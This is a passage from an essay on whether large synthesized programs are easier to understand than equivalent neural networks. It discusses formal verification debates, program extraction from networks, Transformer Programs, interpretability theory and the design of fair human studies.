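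Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, gives a practical reason to care about understanding. He expects that if mathematicians understood the new ideas in OpenAI's papers, they would use them to do all sorts of new things. A certificate that a theorem is true lets people use the theorem without teaching them the method behind it.

### The objection of 1979

De Millo and colleagues had another objection to program verification besides the informal step. They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading the proof, doubting it, putting it in their own words, generalizing it and using it, rather than by checking a formal derivation. Their confidence grows as the theorem survives this process. Nobody would do this with the verification of a program, they argued, because it is long, shallow and dull. They imagined a programmer who submits 300 lines of code, gets back a 20,000-line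 verification and the word "VERIFIED", and has to accept the result on blind faith. They added that real programs are too large and flawed ever to receive that message, and concluded that verification was "bound to fail".

*Communications of the ACM*, which had published the paper, printed replies that November as *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport compared a program with no demonstration of its correctness to a conjecture. Another correspondent distinguished whether a program meets its specification from whether the specification is what users want, and conceded that only the first can be proved. The same letter compared verifiers with compilers, which produce machine code that people rely on without reading.

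The prediction that software verification would fail has turned out to be wrong. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, cites Leroy's verified C compiler as a counterexample, which increased confidence both in the compiler and in the programs compiled with it. The proof for zlib is a more recent example.

*The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) renews the objection against OpenAI's proofs, pointing out that a checker is software too. In the summer of 2026, the Lean kernel accepted invalid AI-generated proofs, including a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, and an independent checker called Nanoda also missed the errors. This is a good reason to use several checkers that don't share a design. Fukui reports that several independently written checkers accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and that two of them have been formally proved never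 to accept an invalid proof.

A failed check can help people find what is wrong, so DeMillo and Lipton are too pessimistic about failed checks when they describe a machine-checked proof as a single bit of information, verified or not verified. Fukui, a psychiatrist, tried to formalize his own proof of a well-known problem about magic squares. To formalize it in Lean, he had to state one step as a separate claim, and he then saw that his manuscript had never proved it. The five failed sorting tests helped in the same way on a smaller scale.

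The remaining objection is that nobody learns anything from a proof they can't read. This matters more for a theorem, which mathematicians value partly for its methods, than for a compression library, which most people only want to work. But it does matter to whoever has to change the library. In 1979, De Millo and colleagues saw no reason to expect that verifying a modified program would be easier than verifying the original. The correspondent who defended verification replied that the proofs of unchanged subroutines still hold. Today a maintainer can also rerun an automatic checker after every edit to find out whether the program still meets its specification. They can do this without understanding the rest of the program, but they still have to work out which change to try.

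## A large synthesized program compared with an equivalent neural network

Two small cases show that it isn't necessarily easier to work out what to change in a synthesized program than in a neural network trained to do the same job. Many people expect it to be easier because a program consists of code.

Anyone can write a neural network out as code. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, do this with controllers for simulated machines. One of their examples drives an underpowered car out of a valley, which the car can leave only by rocking back and forth. The controller amounts to a network with a single layer. It computes a score for each of three actions and takes the highest (the variable names here replace the original ones):

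```python
push_left  =  0.969 * position - 30.830 * velocity + 0.575
coast      = -0.205 * position + 22.592 * velocity - 0.630
push_right = -0.763 * position +  8.237 * velocity + 0.054
```

Subtracting the third line from the first shows that the controller favors left over right when the velocity is below 0.044 × position + 0.013. Near the bottom of the valley, where the position is about −0.5, it pushes left if the car is rolling left at more than about 0.009 units per step. So it mostly pushes the way the car is already going, which builds up the swing.

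This code is legible because it has only nine constants. Even at 810 lines an hour, someone working full time would need more than 600 years to read a network with a billion constants, printed one to a line. The reader would know every multiplication but not the purpose of any of them. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023) point out in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* that a neural network is itself a program in a language for adding layers and units.

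The other case is parity, the question of whether a list of bits contains an odd number of ones. A loop can answer it by flipping a variable at every 1:

```python
def parity(bits):
    odd = 0
    for b in bits:
        odd = odd ^ b
    return odd
```

A decision tree, which is a set of nested if-statements, can also determine whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of 1s. But if the tree tests one bit at a time, it has to test every bit on every path, because a single unread bit could reverse the answer. For 20 bits, the tree therefore needs a separate leaf, or endpoint that gives an answer, for each of the 1,048,576 possible inputs.

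A neural network with 20 hidden units does much better than the tree. The first unit switches on if the input contains at least one 1, the second if it contains at least two, and so on. The output adds the odd-numbered units and subtracts the even-numbered ones. For example, if the input contains three 1s, the output is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1.

| | Loop | Tree | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 5 lines | 1,048,576 leaves | about 440 numbers |
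| Work for one answer | 20 steps | 20 questions | about 400 additions |
| What one part stands for | "odd so far" | one exact sequence of bits | "at least k ones" |

### Why code might be easier to understand, and why it might not

People who favor programs point out that code runs in discrete steps, so a condition is either true or false. Code also has reusable parts with boundaries, and a programmer can trace which lines ran and what values they produced. So it seems that a person can understand even a very long program one piece at a time.

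That conclusion also assumes that the pieces mean something and that only a few of them matter to any given question. Neither assumption always holds. The pieces of deep learned libraries often don't correspond to anything a person would name. The parity tree has discrete steps and exact traces, but more than a few of those steps can matter to a single question.

The opposing view is that any model becomes opaque when it is large enough. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) separates three properties that people conflate when they call a model transparent. A model is simulatable if a person can take in all of it and work through its calculations in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns the method that produced the model, such as whether training provably always reaches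 the same solution.

Simulatability can mean that a person can read the whole model or only that a person can work through one prediction. A decision tree with a million leaves may need only 20 questions to reach an answer, so a person could follow a single prediction but could not realistically read the whole tree. Lipton concludes that linear models, lists of rules and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, and that large ones may be less transparent than a compact neural network. The parity table is an example. Researchers who compare supposedly interpretable models still have to take size into account. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for example, caps the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

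Decomposability can also mislead, because a reader can understand one part of a model and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. In Lipton's example, a model predicts flu from vaccination and other inputs. The weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether those inputs include old age or a weak immune system, so it would be wrong to read the weight as "vaccination causes flu". Most synthesizers have no more algorithmic transparency than neural networks do, since a second evolutionary search may end with a quite different program.

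Some defenders of neural networks add that the task itself makes these models hard to understand. A model that predicts human writing well has to capture something about chess, medicine, rhyme and many other subjects, so a program that did equally well would also be enormous. This is a good argument against expecting a short program, but a long one could still be easier to understand than the network. It could keep its chess rules in one place and its rhymes in another, and changing one entry in a list of facts could change every answer that depends on it. In a network, the same unit often takes part in several unrelated computations, which adds a difficulty that the task doesn't require. Nobody has built a program of this kind that matches a large language model, so the evidence comes from smaller tasks.

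### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should design models for serious decisions, such as those in criminal justice or healthcare, to be interpretable from the start. Rudin thinks that explaining a black box afterward perpetuates bad practice and could do great harm. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) makes the same case and suggests that high-stakes decisions may never need a black box. It recommends aiming for an interpretable model that is as accurate as the black box.

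Lipton had already given a reason not to dismiss explanations made after a decision. People explain their own decisions this way, and listeners find the explanations useful even though nobody can inspect how the speaker's brain reached the decision. But an explanation of a model's decision made this way can also be wrong about the model.

Rudin's advice depends on whether an equally good interpretable model exists, and that varies with the task. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023) trained such a model, a decision tree with small formulas at its leaves, to drive a simulated car along a stretch of the I-94 highway in Michigan. The tree had four leaves and 49 parameters and scored 911, while a neural network with 862 parameters scored 901. Neither had a collision or made an unsafe lane change in ten test drives. A network with 71,426 parameters scored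 897 and had one collision.

The result was the opposite for the video game Seaquest, where the controller has to handle 180 input values. None of the small trees, formulas or networks that Kohler and colleagues trained could play it well enough to count as solving it. A better search might find a program that can, but that program might be too large to interpret. Rudin argues for models that people can understand, whether or not they are code.

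### What a computer can find out about each kind of model

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proposes comparing models' interpretability without relying on human readers. The researchers choose a question about a model's behavior on an input, such as how small a change to the input would alter the output. For that question, one class of models is strictly more interpretable than another if answering it for the first is in an easier complexity class.

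Decision trees do well by this standard. Each leaf of a tree covers a box-shaped region of possible inputs. To find the smallest change to an input that alters the answer, a computer measures the distance from that input to each box with a different answer and takes the shortest. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* shows that this takes time proportional to the number of nodes times the number of inputs. For neural networks, the same problem is NP-complete.

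These results measure time relative to the size of the model, which favors the tree. A parity tree for 60 bits would have more than 10¹⁸ leaves, too many to store, while the corresponding network would need fewer than 4,000 numbers. Programs with unlimited loops are the hardest to analyze because of Rice's theorem, which doesn't apply to feed-forward networks. Complexity theory therefore supports restricted kinds of program, but not code in general. It also concerns what a tool can work out, and the tool's answer may not help a person understand the model.

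### Turning a trained network into a program

Readable programs can be recovered from some neural networks, so networks are not opaque by nature. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a system that recovers such programs automatically for simple tasks. MIPS trains a network that reads a list one item at a time and keeps a few numbers as its memory. It looks for the smallest network that makes no mistakes, then records the values that the memory takes.

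For the task of adding two binary numbers, these values fell into four tight clusters. Four clusters can represent two bits, which here were the current digit of the answer and the carry. MIPS replaced the clusters with bits, searched for the shortest formulas connecting them, and produced the familiar method of adding column by column and carrying a 1.

Another task was to add up the last five numbers in a list. Condensed a little, the program that MIPS extracted from the untouched network looks like this, where s is the input and ys collects the answers:

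```python
a, b, c, d, e = 198, -11, -3, 483, 0
for x in s:
    a, b, c, d, e = (-b + c + 190, b - c - d - e + x + 480,
                     b - e + 8, -b + e - x + 472, a + b - e - 187)
    ys.append(483 - d)
```

MIPS can also simplify a network before extracting the program, by changing how the memory stores its information without changing the output. The result is much clearer:

```python
a, b, c, d, e = 0, 0, 0, 0, 0
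for x in s:
    a, b, c, d, e = x, a, b, c, d
    ys.append(a + b + c + d + e)
```

One test is enough to show that the two programs are equivalent. Given a 1 followed by zeros, each returns 1 five times and then only zeros, and after the sixth step all its variables are back at their starting values. Both programs only add and subtract, so the output for a list is the sum of the responses to each of its numbers, and the programs must agree on every list. The untidy version is already code, with five variables and a plain loop, but most readers would find it about as informative as the network's weights.

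MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. Michaud and colleagues compared it with the language model GPT-4 Turbo, which solved 30 from examples but missed 13 that MIPS solved. Newer language models would probably do better. The networks were tiny, with 1 to 81 numbers in memory, and the published programs are about a dozen lines long. MIPS often failed when a network used its memory for continuous quantities instead of separate values, as in finding the most frequent number in a list, because it can't turn a network into discrete steps if the network doesn't compute that way.

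### Networks that are programs from the start

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, avoid the extraction problem by restricting the network during training. Their network, called a Transformer Program, is a restricted form of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Each component may read only certain named variables and must write its result to a new one. By the end of training, every component follows a discrete rule, and a tool can print these rules as a Python program that computes exactly what the network does.

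The table gives the best program's length for several tasks, before and after a tool removed unnecessary code, and the share of output symbols that were correct. Inputs had at most 16 symbols for the bracket task and at most eight for the others.

| Task | Lines | Lines after pruning | Correct symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count how often each symbol occurs | 324 | 160 | 100% |
| Sort | 1,503 | 635 | 99.8% |
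| Reverse | 1,893 | 713 | 99.8% |
| Rank symbols by frequency | 1,880 | 666 | 75.7% |
| Check one type of bracket | 9,975 | 892 | 99.3% |

A person can write the reversal program in three lines of the same notation. The learned programs are longer partly because they use different methods. One component of a sorting program looks for a 1 when filling the early positions and a 4 when filling most of the later ones, then makes those answers more likely. Friedman and colleagues could follow such components with an ordinary debugger, but they acknowledge that the programs can be "complicated and non-intuitive". They add that a program for a harder task may be better understood as a collection of rules than as one algorithm.

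Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, show both how much people can learn from reading such a program and where reading it stops helping. One of their counting programs had a perfect score on a sample of test inputs but answered six when given seven 4s in a row. Reading the code revealed that the program counted seven correctly but that its list of possible answers ended at six, because no training example had seven as its answer. After Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts and retrained five models, the models gave the right answer for all 335,922 possible inputs. Few people could have found the missing label so directly in an ordinary network.

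Their program for ranking symbols by frequency was much harder to understand. It has over 2,000 lines and 96 learned components. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the right answer is 4, 3, 1, but the program returns 4, 4, 1. Lee and colleagues traced the error in the second position to the scores for 3 and 4.

| Part of the score | For 3 | For 4 |
|---|---|---|
| All other components | 15.894 | 15.797 |
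| The component that counts 4s | −8.584 | −1.445 |
| Total | 7.310 | 14.353 |

The component counts the 4s correctly. Its result lowers the score for 3 far more than the score for 4, which reverses their order. This explains one wrong answer completely, but Lee and colleagues did not work out how the program ranks symbols overall. A retrained version answered 4, 1, 1 instead, through a similar interaction between a correct count and the final scores.

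The ranking program has the discrete steps, named variables and exact traces that are supposed to make code understandable. But its last step adds up weighted scores from many components, so a reader can't judge how one component affects the answer without knowing what the rest do. An ordinary network has the same problem, and a synthesized program can easily have it too whenever it combines many small rules by adding up their votes.

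Printing a network as code can also reduce accuracy. Lee and colleagues extracted a program from a network at a point in training when it had not yet settled on discrete rules. The network got 90.5% of addition problems right, while the program got 14.2%. In the hardest setting that Friedman and colleagues tried, Transformer Programs were more than 50 percentage points less accurate than ordinary transformers. For some tasks, the program and the network are therefore not yet equivalent enough to compare.

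### Tests of programs that control agents

Many researchers synthesize a program to serve as an agent's policy, which chooses its next action, because they expect a program to be more interpretable than a neural network, but they have seldom tested this. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018) says that interpretability "cannot be easily demonstrated via experiments" and offers examples of its code instead. In 2023, Bashir and colleagues knew of no systematic evaluation. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) calls its policies more interpretable than networks and leaves human studies to future work.

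Bashir and colleagues tried to measure a program's legibility with language models. One copy of GPT-4 explains the program in everyday language, without jargon or line-by-line instructions. Another copy is given only the explanation and tries to rebuild the program. The score depends on how similarly the two programs behave. Ten ordinary C programs all scored 1, while ten programs that did the same jobs but had won a contest for unreadable code all scored 0.

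Bashir and colleagues also tested 20 synthesized policies for a strategy game. Versions rebuilt from explanations of the policies chose the same action as the originals about 94% of the time. Agreement fell to 87% after the researchers added ten useless lines to each policy, and to 73% with 23 useless lines. A different policy picked at random from the same set also agreed 73% of the time, so by this measure the explanations no longer helped. Evolved programs contain similar useless code, so it is risky to judge their legibility before cleaning them up. But the printed example has only about ten lines, the reader was a language model, and the researchers didn't score any neural networks.

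Kohler and colleagues compared programs with networks using about 40,000 small policies, but no human readers. They rewrote each policy as plain Python without hidden library calls. They measured how long it took to choose an action, as a stand-in for the effort of working out one decision, and its size in bytes, as a stand-in for the effort of reading all of it. These measures correspond to Lipton's two meanings of simulatability. Decision trees chose actions faster, but networks could be smaller. The best compromise between simplicity and performance was a network for landing a spacecraft and a tree for the video game Pong.

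Most studies with people have either asked for opinions or not included a neural network for comparison. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) asked 19 AI experts which of four policies seemed most interpretable and told them they didn't have to read the policies carefully. Their answers can show which format looks clearest, but not whether anyone understood the policies. *ReShap* (2026) used a better task, asking people to look at a moment in an Atari game and use the policy to work out what the agent would do next. They saw only the interpretable policy for that task, so the results can't show whether a network would have made it harder.

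The driving paper comes closest to a direct comparison. Participants worked out the decisions of a tree, a neural network and a policy written as a paragraph of text, and they found the tree easier and quicker to simulate than the network. That makes sense for trees of this size. On one path through the paper's tree for landing a spacecraft, a reader checks three conditions and then sets the main engine to 2.1 times the craft's angle plus 0.2. However, the result covers only the prediction test, and a result from a tree with a few leaves is weak evidence about a program of 2,000 lines.

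### How far people can read networks

Researchers have also made networks easier to understand without turning them into code. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers with most weights forced to zero, then looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could still perform a simple task. These circuits were about a sixteenth the size of those in ordinary networks that predicted text about equally well. Disabling only the circuit made the network much worse at the task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

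*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in these sparse networks could be explained individually, far more than in ordinary networks. But the same weight can belong to many circuits and contribute differently to each, so an explanation that holds on one set of inputs may not hold on another.

Both results cover only simple behaviors or individual weights. Researchers who study ordinary large networks also usually trace circuits one behavior at a time. They explain a particular answer by following the internal signals that led to it, much as Lee and colleagues explained why their program repeated a 4. People therefore have good explanations of particular answers from both the large network and the 2,000-line program but no account of either as a whole, although the network may be many thousands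 of times larger.

### Comparing the tools

The tools for the two kinds of model correspond more closely than one might expect.

| Task | With a program | With a network |
|---|---|---|
| See what happened on one input | A debugger shows the value of every variable | Software records the output of every unit |
| Find where the model keeps some information | Look for the variable | Train a probe, a small model that tries to read the information from the units |
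| Find out which parts matter | Slicing selects the lines that could affect a result | Ablation disables a part and measures the effect |
| Divide the model into meaningful parts | Use its functions and modules | Learn a feature dictionary, a set of patterns that combine to approximate the units' activity |
| Simplify without changing behavior | Refactoring | Changing how the network stores information, as in MIPS |
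| Check behavior | Run tests | Run tests |

Recording a network's activity is as exact as stepping through a program in a debugger. The debugger's output is easier to interpret because a variable in ordinary code usually stands for one thing and often has a descriptive name. This advantage is smaller for the untidy summing program, whose variables are named a to e.

The tools for networks also leave more room for error. A probe may find information that the network never uses. Ablation can miss a part if another part compensates for it. A feature dictionary only approximates the network, so an explanation built on it may leave out something that matters. Slicing, by contrast, can guarantee that the lines it leaves out don't affect the result, but it is only useful if it leaves out much of the program. In a program like Lee's, where many components contribute to every final score, a slice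 could include most of the code.

### What a fair test would involve

To test whether a large synthesized program is easier to understand than a neural network, researchers would need one of each that do the same task equally well. They would randomly assign analysts to the program or the network and give both groups equal time, equal help from language models, and the best tools for their kind of model. The researchers could start with a Transformer Program, showing one group the Python and the other the weights of the identical network, to isolate the effect of the notation. They could then compare an ordinary network with a program from an unrelated synthesizer, which is closer to the choice engineers face.

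Each of the three tests of understanding would need some care:

- For explanation, analysts could describe how the model works, and someone else could try to rebuild it from the description, including its mistakes.
- For prediction, the questions would have to include inputs on which the model is wrong, such as the one above that produced 4, 4, 1. Otherwise, analysts could answer just from knowing the task.
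- For modification, analysts might have to reverse the order in which the model lists tied symbols, while hidden tests check that nothing else has changed.

In the modification test, an engineer can often change a network by retraining it on new examples, which takes little understanding of how it works. Lee and colleagues repaired their counting program in the same way, although they learned which examples to add by reading the code. The rules would therefore have to allow both retraining and rerunning the synthesizer, or neither.

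The researchers should also repeat the comparison at several sizes to find where the program's advantage disappears, if it does. A ten-line program would probably be easier to understand than any equivalent network, but a million lines of code without meaningful names might not be.

No published study appears to meet these conditions. The driving study compared trees and networks with human readers, but it tested only prediction, not explanation or modification. The labor required is one likely reason. If 128 analysts, the number Borg and colleagues wanted for their maintenance experiment, each spent 40 hours, testing a single program size would take 5,120 hours, or about two and a half years of one person's work.

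Language models could first take the place of people in a cheaper version of the study, similar to the explain-and-rebuild score. The researchers would have to stop the explaining model from listing the network's weights, since the other model could then copy the network without either model understanding it. Bashir and colleagues foresaw this problem and still regard studies with people as the gold standard.
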